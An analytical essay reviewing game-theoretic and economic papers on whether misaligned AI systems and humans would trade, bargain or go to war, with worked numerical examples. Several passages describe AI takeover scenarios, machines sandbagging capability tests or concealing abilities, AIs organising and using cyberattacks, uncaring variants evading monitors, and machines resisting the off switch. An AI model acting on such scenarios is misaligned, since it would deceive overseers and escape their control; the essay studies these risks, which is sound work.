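In Thompson's bleakest case, the machine gets only one chance to take anything. Humans could then protect themselves by producing just enough to live on, leaving nothing worth stealing, so a machine that wanted zinc would have to pay for it in advance. Thompson takes the idea from a study of how people in precolonial west central Africa traded with bandits. If the machine isn't patient enough to wait for delivery, it ignores the humans, who are left with just enough to live on.

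Thompson says that human welfare gets worse from each of these cases to the next. That isn't obvious in the last case, since a machine that pays in advance gives humans the best outcome in that game. But he claims only that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted machine that humans can neither punish nor leave, not that people would be happy under one that pays in advance. He also applies the argument to slavery, where a patient owner would feed and educate slaves if that raised their output.

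This taxation counts as conflict, even if nobody fights back. In the bleakest case, a strike would hurt the machine, so no matter how many bombs it has, it isn't overwhelmingly superior in the strict sense.

The larger difficulty is that Thompson assumes the machine needs humans to produce the zinc. He defends this in a footnote with comparative advantage, arguing that the machine would have better uses for its own effort, such as interstellar engineering. But in his model, the machine can't choose to clear the humans away and use their land and energy itself. Suppose, continuing the invented numbers, that doing so would yield nothing in the first year, while the machine built its own mines, and 90 units in every later year. A machine that valued next year's zinc at less than half of this year's would steal everything at once. One that valued it at between half and two thirds would tax the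 humans, and one that valued it at more than two thirds would replace them. Patience, which protects humans in Thompson's account, could therefore lead the machine to replace them if it had that option.

Farmers had a long-term interest in their horses too. It lasted until they could buy a tractor.

Thompson briefly considers a machine that needs nothing from us but harms us as a side effect, and suggests we might bribe it to stop. But if the machine needs nothing from us, it is hard to see what we could offer it.

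### Would a machine build something stronger than itself?

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans asks whether a selfish machine would ever become strong enough to have these choices. He begins with what economists call a jungle, an economy in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. In this economy, a machine stronger than every human ends up with everything if it always gains from having more, but humans keep whatever is left if it has enough before then.

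Gans, however, supposes that a paper-clip machine starts with no power and can get it only by building another AI that specializes in accumulating power. That second AI would be stronger than its maker and have a different goal, so it could take the paper-clip machine's resources as easily as ours. The paper-clip machine therefore faces the same problem with its creation that we face with ours. It is clever enough to foresee this, so it doesn't build the second AI. It may build AIs that do research, but it gets its materials by voluntary trade, so Gans concludes that it can't make humans worse off.

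Gans acknowledges that the argument depends on the machine being unable to strengthen itself directly. If a machine could improve its own abilities and keep its original goal, it would face no threat from a separate creation, and it would again take everything. He leaves open which kind of machine we should expect. The argument also doesn't apply to a power-seeking AI that humans build themselves, which armies might want.

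Voluntary trade can still leave some people worse off. Mohseni points out that machines might outbid humans for land and energy without stealing anything. Landowners could get rich that way, while people who had only their work to sell might struggle to buy food.

### How much the machine would have to care

An insatiable machine that doesn't need humans and can't be hurt by them has no selfish reason to leave them anything. Humans can then be as well off as before only if the machine cares about them. Mohseni represents this care by a number, α, between 0 and 1. At 0 the machine gives weight only to its own goal, and at 1 only to human welfare.

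To leave humans the share they need, the machine gives up what it could have made with that share. This is κh, where κ is its capability, meaning its output per unit of resources. In return it gets human welfare at the level before AI, b, to which it gives weight α. The trade is worthwhile to the machine only if αb is greater than (1 − α)κh, which means that

α > κh / (κh + b).

In Mohseni's formula for human welfare, b is about 0.63. If h is a quarter, as in the earlier illustration, the machine's care must exceed about 0.28 at a capability of 1, 0.80 at 10 and 0.98 at 100. These are minimums, and a machine that could dictate its terms would have to care somewhat more, roughly 0.40, 0.87 and 0.99 at the same three capabilities.

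These minimums depend on the units used to measure capability, so the last one does not mean that a machine must be 98% aligned. If we counted the machine's paper clips in boxes of ten, a capability of 10 would become 1, and the minimum would drop from 0.80 to 0.28 with no change in what the machine did. Mohseni's only claim about the number itself is that, in any fixed units, it approaches 1 as capability grows.

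Even this assumes that the machine's goals are insatiable, so that what it could do with an extra unit of resources keeps growing, without limit, compared with what that unit does for humans. If AI instead made humans more productive just as fast, so that resources became 40 times as productive for us while the machine's capability rose from 1 to 10, we would need only a fortieth of the resources and the minimum would stay at 0.28. Mohseni accepts this but doubts that it could continue, because there is a limit to how much technology can reduce the land, food and energy that people need.

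He also tested the model on thousands of combinations of values. Where the machine was highly independent, strong in bargaining and able to do humans a lot of damage, the median care required was 0.98 if the value of its goal grew with its capability, and 0.51 if it didn't. The gap shows how much the result depends on that premise, but the figures aren't forecasts, because they also depend on the ranges he chose.

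A machine that cares enough about humans would also have to keep caring, or at least its successors would. Mohseni imagines many AI variants that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. A caring variant leaves some of its resources to humans, while an uncaring one keeps everything unless somebody catches and punishes it. The uncaring variant spreads faster if its expected punishment is smaller than the share the caring one gives away.

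Suppose the caring variant gives away 25% of what it has, while monitors catch four fifths of uncaring variants and take half of what those have. Uncaring variants then lose 40% on average, more than the caring variant gives away, and die out. If the monitors catch only two fifths, uncaring variants lose 20% on average and take over. Things are worse if the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, because each variant that turns uncaring leaves one fewer monitor. If such monitors caught four fifths at first, uncaring variants would take over once they made up more than 37.5% of the population.

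Punishment here includes developers retiring a model and customers leaving it, so at present the result mostly describes ordinary product testing. The result becomes threatening if detection gets harder as machines get smarter, which seems likely. One devoted machine couldn't offset the others, because it would keep giving resources away while they grew.

### Too unimportant to harm

Far stronger machines might have so little to do with us that it would hardly matter whether they cared about us. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, mainly argues for giving AIs legal rights, but in a comment underneath he says that as machines take over the economy, it will become easier for them to harm humans and they will have less reason to do so. Hunter-gatherers, for example, almost never get in the way of what modern city-dwellers want. People who disliked hunter-gatherers' policies would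 have a reason to oppose them if hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, but they don't run them.

Barnett anticipates the reply that we treat wild animals badly without any wish to hurt them. He thinks humans would fare better than wild animals because we can negotiate agreements and might enhance ourselves enough to keep up. He also thinks AIs might develop a norm against harming weaker agents, since today's AIs could one day be the weaker ones. He expects that humans could at least secure a comfortable retirement, though he admits he hasn't fully defended this.

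The argument is good where it treats humans as obstacles, but weaker where humans have something the machines want. Yudkowsky mentions that Europeans arriving in the Americas could have traded peacefully with the people living there. But the Europeans didn't necessarily value those people's labour more than their land. A critic who replied to Barnett feared that machines would offer humans steadily worse deals as we had less to bargain with, until the only offer was a painless death if we didn't resist.

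Mohseni attributes to Barnett a related argument that satisfying humans who care only about consumption takes few resources, so a machine with a limited goal has little reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees, but adds that people may also want the power to correct the machine, which brings back the conflict over the off switch. Even a machine with a limited goal would have to care about us to some extent before it accepted correction.

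An insatiable machine would have little reason to spare humans just because doing so would take few of its resources. The Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sun's light. Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence for that light to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion at the time, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to pay. Yudkowsky grants that Arnault might pay if he liked the cause, but then his reason would be that he liked it, not that the sum was small.

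Mohseni's formula shows why a machine's wealth might make no difference to whether it spares us. By sparing us, the machine gives up κh paper clips, the number it could have made from what we use. If its resources grow a billionfold, our share of them becomes a billion times smaller, but the same land and sunlight would still make the same number of paper clips. A machine that valued every paper clip equally would lose as much by sparing us as before. The loss would matter less to it only if it valued each extra paper clip less when it already had many, as is true of many human wants. Whether a trained machine's goals would work like that is an open question, and it matters more here than how rich the machine gets.

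These views differ mainly on whether humans are worth more to the machine than the resources they use. Thompson assumes that humans are worth more, because the machine wants what they produce. Barnett thinks that the machine would have little use for the resources, so humans would be safe even if they were worth almost nothing to it. Mohseni assumes that machines will stop needing humans but will always have a use for what humans have. If both are true, humans will survive only if the machines are kind. Gans hopes that the machine never gets strong enough to choose what happens to humans.

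No machine is close to being independent of humans yet, since people still build the power stations and repair the computers. As machines learn to do that work, our value to them will fall. If a machine had an insatiable goal, our value to it would eventually fall below the value of our land and energy, unless we remained better than any machine at something it needed.

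## Would nearly matched sides fight or make a deal?

Machines and humans might keep the peace even if neither had any use for the other's work, because a fight would destroy part of whatever they were fighting over. Two brothers who spend half of their inheritance on lawyers would both have done better to split it at the start. In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) concludes that there is a significant chance humans and machines would fight anyway.

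He considers only machines whose goals conflict with ours, that can anticipate what others will do, and that have roughly a human level of power. He leaves out much weaker machines because they would pose little risk. He leaves out dramatically stronger ones because models of strategic conflict don't apply when one side is so much more powerful, as when people step on anthills. That leaves what he calls a wide "middle" range of capabilities. One reader doubted that this range is wide. If it is narrow, the paper's argument may apply only to a short period.

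### Fighting over a shrinking pot

In his 1995 article *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon tried to explain why wars happen when they harm both sides so much. He showed that under very broad conditions, some settlement exists that both sides would prefer to fighting. For example, when the United States wanted Louisiana, military threats in the Senate apparently made Napoleon more eager to sell it, and the two countries agreed on a sale without fighting.

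Goldstein starts with a pot of resources worth 1. If the two sides fight, the machines win with probability p, the winner takes everything, and the war destroys a fraction d of the pot. The machines expect p(1 − d) from fighting, and humans expect (1 − p)(1 − d). With an even chance of victory and a war that destroys 20% of the pot, each side expects 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. Any split that gives each side between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than a war.

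In general, the machines' share of a peaceful deal has to lie between

p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

The lower end is what the machines expect from a war, and the upper end is what remains after humans get what they expect from one. (The paper's preprint gives the upper end as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is the humans' expected share and has to be subtracted from 1.) The distance between the two ends is always d, so the sides can bargain over exactly as much as a war would destroy, whatever the odds of winning.

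In the model, a side prefers war to the existing arrangement only if it expects to get more from war than it already has. Humans own practically everything now, so machines could reach that point long before they were as strong as humans. Suppose the machines control nothing they value and have a 5% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of everything at stake. They expect to get 4% of the original total from fighting, which is more than they have now. Humans expect to get 76%, so they would do better to hand over anything less than 24% than to fight. Machines could therefore have a reason to threaten humans quite early, and humans would have a reason to make concessions.

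### A bad peace

A deal that both sides prefer to war can still be very bad for one of them. If the machines have a 99% chance of winning and a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, a peaceful deal leaves humans with between 0.8% and 20.8% of the total. Humans would give up at least 79% without any fighting. The model doesn't determine where in that range the deal would fall, but machines that could dictate their terms, as in Mohseni's model of trade, would have no reason to offer much more than 0.8%.

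Even the 0.208 figure depends on the war being destructive, and machines that far ahead might win almost undamaged. If a war would destroy only a thousandth of the pot, humans could get between about 0.010 and 0.011. A deal would still be possible, but it would save so little that the trouble of negotiating, or slight doubts about whether humans would keep their word, could outweigh the savings. Goldstein leaves out much stronger machines for a similar reason, because he expects conflict to be less destructive as the gap in power grows.

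### When both sides expect to win

The reasoning so far applies when both sides agree about the odds. If each instead believes its own chance of winning is 0.7, each demands at least 0.56 of a pot worth 1, so no split can satisfy both.

Smaller errors don't always prevent a deal. Overconfidence is most likely to prevent one when the sides expect a war to destroy little. If a war would destroy a fifth of the pot, a deal remains possible until the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1.25, so two sides that each put their chances at 0.6 could still agree. If it would destroy half, both could be certain of victory and still lose nothing by splitting the pot evenly.

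Goldstein expects humans and machines to misjudge the odds more badly than human enemies usually do. Developers measure AI partly with multiple-choice tests, and nobody knows how to turn a percentage of correct answers into a chance of winning a war. The two sides might fight over large parts of the internet, where armies have little experience, and biological weapons might have no effect on a machine. Machines may also make decisions in nanoseconds, and they often use surprising strategies in situations unlike their tests. Their plans emerge from training, so developers can't look them up in the code. Human enemies have often fought each other before, but there will be no record of war with machines until the first one happens.

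All this makes the odds hard to know, but it doesn't by itself make the two sides disagree about them. Shared uncertainty could even make a deal easier to reach, because a side that dislikes risk will accept less to avoid a gamble. Humans facing possible extinction might accept much less than the 0.4 they would expect from an even fight.

Goldstein recognizes this and gives further reasons to expect disagreement. Machines may analyse the same evidence so differently from humans that they reach different conclusions. Many people may assume that machines will always be docile, and so put the human chance of winning at 100%. Either side may also bluff, and bluffs are harder to detect when nobody can measure what the machines can do.

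Bluffing is probably the most important of these. Fearon cites a result by the mathematician Robert Aumann that rational people can't knowingly "agree to disagree" about how likely something is. If a rational opponent is more confident than you expected, you should suspect that it knows something you don't, and adjust your estimate. So rational sides can keep disagreeing only if at least one of them knows something that it has a reason to hide or lie about.

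The 1904 war between Russia and Japan shows how this can happen. According to a history that Fearon quotes, many Russians held the Japanese military in contempt, possibly because the Japanese army had a policy of concealing its strength. The British, who were Japan's allies, judged that strength more accurately. Japan won, though few senior people there seem to have been highly confident of victory.

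A machine could be in Japan's position. Suppose it had found a way to shut down a country's electricity grid. Proving this would help it negotiate, but the proof would also help engineers fix the weakness. It could keep the secret and settle for less than its strength would justify, or it could shut down the grid.

Aumann's result assumes that people begin with the same background beliefs, so Goldstein's point about different ways of reasoning has some force. How much is unclear, because today's language models learn largely from human writing and may think about war more like us than he fears. Even overconfident humans, certain of winning, would do better to concede up to a fifth of the pot than to fight a war that destroyed that much of it. A fifth would satisfy machines that put their own chance of winning at 25% or less. But people who thought of machines as mere tools might never make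 the offer, because they would not think there was anyone to bargain with.

He recommends better tests of the abilities that matter in a war, realistic war games, and more research into how AI systems reach their decisions. These should reduce honest mistakes. They would help less against a machine that gained from looking weak, because it could deliberately do badly on the tests.

### Where would the fighting stop?

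A deal can also fail because one side doesn't trust the other to keep it. The most obvious worry is that the machines will grow stronger and demand more later. Goldstein adds another worry, about how far a war would go once it started.

In many wars, the armies do far less than they could. China and the United States, for example, fought each other in Korea without trying to conquer each other's territory. In one illustration, humans and machines each choose between a limited war and a total one. The first number in each cell is the humans' payoff, and the second is the machines'.

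| | Machines fight a total war | Machines fight a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans fight a total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **Humans fight a limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Each side does best by holding back if the other will too, and by waging total war otherwise. With these numbers, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Promises of restraint don't help much, because even a side planning total war would make one. It would get 0.3 instead of 0.1 if its enemy held back.

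The economist Thomas Schelling noticed that people often solve problems like this without talking, by settling on whatever stands out, which he called a focal point. If several people each have to pick a number above zero, and win a prize only if they all pick the same one, they tend to choose 1. In war, a coastline or the difference between nuclear and ordinary explosives can serve as a stopping place because it stands out. Focal points work better when each side can retaliate in kind, as when two countries spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose.

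Goldstein doubts that humans and machines would find many. Any machine might be able to fight, so there may be no machine civilians to spare in return for ours. There may be no machine cities or farmland either. Data centres may be inside human cities, where attacking them could kill large numbers of people. Human armies get weaker the further they are from home, which helps to keep distant rivals at peace, but distance may not weaken opponents on the same network.

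He may be too quick to conclude that machines would have nothing comparable to lose. They would need chips and electricity, and a machine might care a great deal about its stored copies. Humans could offer to leave those copies alone as long as the machines left hospitals alone. Goldstein discusses similar remedies. One, from the physicist Leo Szilard, is to publish a price list, which might name a computer cluster to be destroyed for each human city destroyed. That would work only if the machines minded losing the cluster roughly as much as we would mind losing the city. Another is to give machines a territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that they have somewhere to build and both sides have a border to respect.

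It is less clear that missing focal points would make war more likely to begin. In the bargaining model, a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. If both sides expected any war to become total and destroy 60% of the pot, each would expect only 40% from fighting even if it was certain of winning, so both would prefer an even split. Fear of total war might therefore help prevent war, but a war that began anyway would be total.

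### Who would sign for the machines?

The model has only two players, but some readers of the paper doubted that all machines would unite on one side and all humans on the other. Machines have no government, so it is unclear how they could fight a war or agree to end one.

Goldstein replies that AIs could develop one gradually. AI workers might first strike against the companies that use them, then pool money for research that benefits all AIs. They could vote online, hold their funds in cryptocurrency, and punish uncooperative machines with cyberattacks. A force that began by protecting machines from rogue humans and other machines might grow until it could resist a small state and collect taxes. Large corporations made up of AIs might reach the same point by getting rich.

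He adds that machines wouldn't need a government to fight. Most wars today are civil wars, and loosely organized rebels can do a lot of damage, especially where the state is already weak. He means his argument to cover one powerful machine, many copies of one, or an alliance of different systems.

Salib and Goldstein point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that even a system running as millions of copies could count as a single decision-maker if the copies had identical goals and could coordinate. This is plausible if the goal is something like making paper clips, but less so if rival companies have set copies of the system to work against each other.

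Disunity would make machines less dangerous but also harder to make a deal with. Goldstein suggests building AI systems that think in very different ways so that they find it hard to join forces. In an example he borrows from Schelling, twenty men fail to overpower one man with only six bullets because they can't coordinate. But twenty kinds of machine that couldn't coordinate an attack probably couldn't agree on a treaty either, and a deal with one kind wouldn't bind the other nineteen.

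Humans are also divided into parties with different interests. Salib and Goldstein observe that a company that shuts down a misaligned machine gets the benefit of replacing it with a better one, while the risk of retaliation falls on everybody who might take the company's side. The company could therefore start fights that humanity as a whole would rather avoid. Political leaders might too. Goldstein imagines them starting a war on AI to distract voters from lost jobs, much as some scholars believe Argentina's rulers used the Falklands war as a distraction in 1982. The waste of war is a good reason for peace only if the people who decide whether to fight also bear the losses. Fearon deliberately left out leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while others bear the losses, though he thought they were very important in practice.

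Another reader objected that nobody can negotiate with a hurricane or an asteroid, and that a disaster caused by AI might be more like those. That could be true of a machine that doesn't plan around people's decisions. Any harm it did would come from indifference, and bargaining theory wouldn't apply. But a machine that does plan around people's decisions, and that humans can still hurt, has a reason to consider an offer even if it doesn't care about us.

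### Giving machines something to lose

Salib and Goldstein propose getting nearly matched sides to cooperate by giving machines the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them or their property. Corporations already have these rights. The proposal doesn't depend on machines being conscious, because its purpose is to protect humans.

They begin with current law, under which an AI system is the property of the company that made it. If the company and the system fought over whether to switch it off, the police and perhaps the army would therefore side with the company. In their illustration, each side can attack or leave the other alone. An attack aims to disable the other side permanently, and attacks by humans include shutting machines down, retraining them or keeping them under total control. In each pair of numbers, the first is what the machines get and the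 second is what humans get.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave machines alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Machines attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Machines leave humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Peace is worth 6,000 in total and mutual attack only 2,000, but each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. The result is much bleaker than in the bargaining model because here a surprise attack wins outright. An advantage from striking first can also ruin a bargain. If striking first raised either side's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8, and fighting destroyed a fifth of the pot, each would expect 0.64 of the original pot from attacking first, and no split could give both sides that much.

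The dilemma may not describe the real situation. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games, including the stag hunt, might fit, and say they chose the dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Threatening machines with punishment would not help, because they already expect the worst. A right not to be deleted would help only sometimes. For example, humans might go on exploiting machines but treat them well enough that obedience is worth 1,500 to the machines and 3,500 to humans. The machines would then prefer obeying to a mutual attack, which would give them 1,000, and humans would prefer exploiting obedient machines to leaving them alone, which would give humans 3,000. But if the prize for a one-sided attack is 3,999 instead of 5,000, there is too little to share, because the machines need more than 1,000 and humans need more than 3,000. Humans could also take the right away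 whenever it became inconvenient.

The two sides also couldn't sign a contract not to fight, because if the machines broke it and won, there would be no court left to hear the case. But courts could enforce small contracts. A machine might design a vaccine in return for some computing time, and then do another job for more. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 of them, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking.

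Property rights matter because a machine gains nothing from a contract if somebody can confiscate its pay. The paper gives the example of Portugal, where the Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants because they couldn't collect debts from those in prison.

The calculation about trade leaves out the possibility that trade will end, or that a side values later gains less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for this would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but that is too optimistic. If a side values each exchange 0.1% less than the one before, all future exchanges together are worth only 3,000, so they can never add up to 5,000. With Salib and Goldstein's payoffs, the reduction must be below 0.06% per exchange for peace to be worth more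 than attacking. If there is one exchange a day, a side that thinks trade has more than about a one in five chance of collapsing in any given year would do better to attack. These numbers are only illustrative, and larger gains from each exchange would make peace more stable, but the sides would still need to expect trade to last.

Trade also doesn't remove a side's reason to attack if it expects to be attacked. If the other side attacks, attacking back is still worth 1,000 and trading is worth nothing. The proposal turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If a lifetime of trade is worth 10,000 to each side, trading is the better choice as long as the other side is at least 17% likely to trade too. If it is worth 5,001, trading is better only when each side is almost certain the other will trade. Salib and Goldstein argue that law could serve as a focal point, since everybody would know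 the rules. Rights that humans had respected for years would presumably do this better than rights announced during a crisis.

Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence among humans. Religious conflict is less common today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. In one experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But in all these cases, the parties could expect to keep needing each other.

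Salib and Goldstein exclude what they call high-power systems, those that could reliably overpower humanity if they chose to. Such machines might need nothing from us and risk nothing by attacking. They suggest that even a superintelligence might fall outside this class if human work remained valuable to it. That seems to confuse motive with ability, since our usefulness would affect whether a machine wanted to overpower us, not whether it could.

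They accept that, even below that level, the rights would protect humans in the long run only while machines still had a use for human work. They think that could be a long time, partly because robots may remain clumsy at delicate tasks. They add in a footnote that humans could set up a system to destroy things the machines valued if the machines took over. That would give the machines more to lose from a war and so widen the range of deals that both sides would prefer to fighting, provided that the system never went off by mistake and could survive an attack by machines skilled at hacking.

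## Would humans have reason to act before the machines overtook them?

Suppose humans and machines agree on fair terms while humans would still probably win a war. The machines keep improving, and a few years later humans would probably lose one. The machines then have no reason to honour the old terms. Humans could foresee this when making the agreement, so they might decide to fight at once, while the odds still favoured them.

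Political scientists call such a change in the odds a power shift. A preventive attack is one that a declining side makes because waiting would leave it worse off. Fearon traces these attacks to a commitment problem. The rising side would promise to restrain itself later, but nobody can hold it to the promise once it is strong. This can happen even if neither side misjudges the other and both agree exactly on the odds, now and later.

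The declining side can have a reason to act without expecting an attack. In Fearon's account, it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once it is weaker. He gives the example of the 1991 Gulf War. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to drive a very hard bargain. Humans could likewise have a reason to act against machines that had no plan to kill anyone.

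### The price of waiting

An example with invented numbers shows when this reason is strong enough. In each of two rounds, humans and machines divide a pot worth 1. If they fight in the first round, the war destroys a fifth of each pot and the winner takes what is left. If they don't fight, the machines grow stronger before the second round, when they will concede only what humans could then get by fighting.

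Humans start with a 70% chance of winning, so fighting at once is worth 0.7 × 1.6, or 1.12, to them. For peace, the machines can offer at most the whole first pot, which is worth 1. If the humans' chance of winning then falls to 20%, they get another 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, in the second round. Peace can therefore be worth as much as 1.16, and humans have no reason to fight. If their chance falls to 10% instead, they get only 0.08 in the second round, so peace is worth at most 1.08 and they fight.

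The machines also lose by this, since their expected payoff from the war is only 0.48. If they could bind themselves to give humans 0.13 of the second pot instead of 0.08, humans would prefer peace and the machines would get 0.87. But once the second round arrives, the machines would get more by breaking that promise and would face no penalty for doing so.

In this example, humans with only an even chance of winning in the first round never attack, however far their chance will later fall, because war is worth 0.8 to them and the machines can immediately offer them 1. They would consider attacking only if their chance of winning were above 62.5%. Humans therefore have the strongest motive to attack while they are well ahead, which is probably also when the machines look least threatening.

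The exact cutoff applies only when there are two rounds. With more rounds, a lasting loss of power hurts humans more, but the machines can still offer them only the current round's pot. Suppose there are four rounds, and humans have an even chance of winning a fight now and a 20% chance in every later round. Fighting now is worth 1.6 to them and peace at most 1.48, so evenly matched humans would fight.

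Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, studies a version with endless rounds. In his version the declining side makes the offers and keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting. If it is patient enough, it attacks when its chance of winning is about to drop by more than

d / (1 − d),

where d is the fraction that a war destroys. If d is a fifth, the drop has to be more than 25 percentage points, whether it starts from 90% or from 50%. Humans whose chance was already below 25% would never attack, because it could not fall that far. So the motive can survive at parity, but it still disappears once humans are far enough behind.

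All these examples leave out the main reason people build better machines, which is that the machines would make the pot bigger. In the earlier two-round case, humans fight because their chance of winning will fall to 10%. But if improved machines would make the second pot more than one and a half times as large, and a war would prevent that, humans would do better to wait and take a small share of the larger pot.

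The examples also assume that a victory lasts. People who had beaten one machine would still know how to build another, and they would have to stop everybody else from doing so. They also assume that war destroys only a fifth of what is at stake. If it destroyed half, even humans certain to win would have no reason to attack in the two-round example.

### Sudden falls and slow ones

A sudden fall in the humans' chance of winning a war is more dangerous than a gradual fall of the same size. In an example with three rounds, their chance falls from 70% to 20%. If it falls all at once after the first round, war is worth 1.68 to them and peace at most 1.32, so they fight. If it is 45% in the second round, they are still strong enough then to insist on 0.72 from the last two rounds. Peace can then be worth 1.72, more than war, so they don't fight.

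Goldstein expects the power of machines to grow in jumps. Overall, AI models improve fairly predictably with more data and computing power, but he cites experiments in which larger models abruptly became able to do tasks that smaller ones couldn't. Some of that abruptness may come from tests that give no credit for a partly correct answer. Machines that worked on improving machines could make the jumps larger.

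He also quotes the political scientist Jack Levy on why speed matters. A fast shift gives the declining side less time to build up its strength, find allies or reach an understanding with its rival. Its leaders may also take the speed as a sign of how far ahead the rival will end up. Levy thinks the motive to act early is much weaker if the rival is unlikely ever to overtake them, which offers some reassurance, but only to people who expect AI progress to level off.

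Goldstein wants humans to limit how fast AI systems improve and to rule out systems that improve themselves, but machines might strongly object to these restrictions.

### Bargaining over the off switch

Some of the things humans and machines would bargain over are themselves sources of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted Finland to give up some tiny islands that he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they feared he would use the islands to press for more. This led to a war that, in Fearon's view, both sides clearly wanted to avoid.

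Goldstein thinks the off switch and the right to self-improvement are like those islands, because a machine becomes weaker if it accepts an off switch, and humans become weaker if they let a machine improve itself. He sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, since letting a machine improve a little would still shift power slightly.

But two sides may be able to manage small shifts without fighting. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which each concession changes the odds of winning a future war. If small concessions change the odds only slightly, the two sides never fight. The rising side keeps asking for more, but always stops just short of the point where the other side would prefer war. Fighting breaks out only if some concession makes the odds jump. Powell finds that if war destroys a fixed fraction of what is at stake, it takes a big jump to make fighting certain.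 When that fraction is a fifth, the jump must again be at least 25 percentage points.

On this view Goldstein is too pessimistic about self-improvement, because humans could allow a machine a little more computing power at a time. That might not work if a small increase in computing power sometimes produced a great leap in ability. The off switch is harder to divide, because it either works or doesn't, though humans might give it up for some machines and keep it for others. Humans could avoid war in this way and still lose. Each concession would be no worse for them than a war, but by the end they might have conceded nearly everything.

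The rising side may also have a reason to restrain itself. Fearon points out that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, to give them less reason to attack. A machine might likewise accept an off switch so that humans would have less reason to attack it early.

### What declining powers have done

The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". Fearon quotes this and looks more closely at 1914. Russia was reforming its army and modernizing its railways, and German leaders feared its growing strength. Even without invading Germany, a stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which might have broken up Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might have liked to promise that it wouldn't, but Fearon thinks such a promise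 would have been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing.

Even so, he doubts this fear caused the war by itself. When the crisis began, German leaders seem to have hoped Russia would back down. Their fear of its growth made them more willing to risk a war over something else. If humans behaved the same way, fear of future machines might make them reckless in a smaller dispute, perhaps over who controlled a data centre, even if nobody ever decided on a preventive war.

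Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, which Goldstein also cites, is a clearer case of a preventive attack. Israel destroyed the reactor before it began operating, to keep Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, but did not try to conquer Iraq. Israel risked much less than the sides in the two-round example, where everything is at stake in a war, and humans who disabled a single data centre or system might too. An attack that risks little can be worth making to prevent quite a small power shift, but it may not achieve much. Iraq went on trying to build a bomb in secret until the Gulf War, and people who destroyed one dangerous machine could face the same problem with whoever built the next.

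We can't tell how often declining powers attack by looking only at cases in which one did. The United States overtook Britain economically in the late nineteenth century, and Britain did not go to war to stop it. In the 1890s Britain accepted arbitration after the Americans took Venezuela's side in a border dispute with British Guiana, and in 1901 it gave up its treaty right to a say in any canal across Central America. A war would have been expensive, and Canada was hard to defend. It probably mattered more that Britain could expect to live fairly well in a world where America was stronger. Goldstein notes that some scholars think the danger depends largely on whether the rising power is content with existing arrangements, and that profitable trade can help keep it content.

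The United States did not attack the Soviet Union either, although President Eisenhower seems to have considered it. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviets indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship, and that the country might then have to consider starting a war at the most favourable moment.

Eisenhower's reason was different from Germany's. In Powell's model of it, a side can prefer war even if its odds of winning stay the same. If the two sides are very patient and their defences together use up a larger fraction of their resources each year than a war would destroy, at least one of them prefers to fight. Humans who had to guard every power station and inspect every data centre forever might eventually make the same comparison.

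Being overtaken by machines could be worse for humans than being overtaken by America was for Britain. Britain remained rich and independent, while nobody can say what misaligned machines would leave us. But humans can slow the machines' rise by not building the next ones. Germany had no such option in 1914, because it couldn't stop Russia's railways without fighting Russia.

### Stopping without attacking

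Humans could halt development by not building or training more capable machines, or they could attack by disabling machines that already exist. Only an attack is clearly conflict in the sense used here, though a halt would become conflict if humans had to force it on machines that were improving themselves.

A halt that works is usually better for humans than an attack. Suppose that in the two-round example humans could freeze their chance of winning at 70%. They could then expect 0.56 per round from fighting, or 1.12 in total, so a peaceful deal would have to give them at least that much. It could give them as much as 1.52, because nothing would be destroyed. By halting, they would give up only what better machines would have produced.

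In Mohseni's model, humans can halt the change to more capable and more independent machines after a first period, which keeps the existing deal in place. If they don't, the two sides make a new deal on the terms the stronger machines can get. Humans halt when the new deal would leave them worse off than the old one. If they would halt at one level of machine independence and bargaining power, they would also halt at any higher level where a deal was still possible. Halting is often wasteful, because some later division would have left both sides better off. If the machine could commit in advance to such a division, humans would never halt wastefully.

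In Mohseni's worked example, a machine that cares moderately about humans leads to more halts than one that doesn't care about them at all. He takes a machine whose capability rises fiftyfold between the two periods and tries many combinations of independence and bargaining power in the second period. Humans halt wastefully in 65% of these combinations if the machine gives no weight to human welfare, and in 86% if its care is 0.8 on his scale from 0 to 1. The figure falls to 43% at 0.99 and reaches zero by 0.998.

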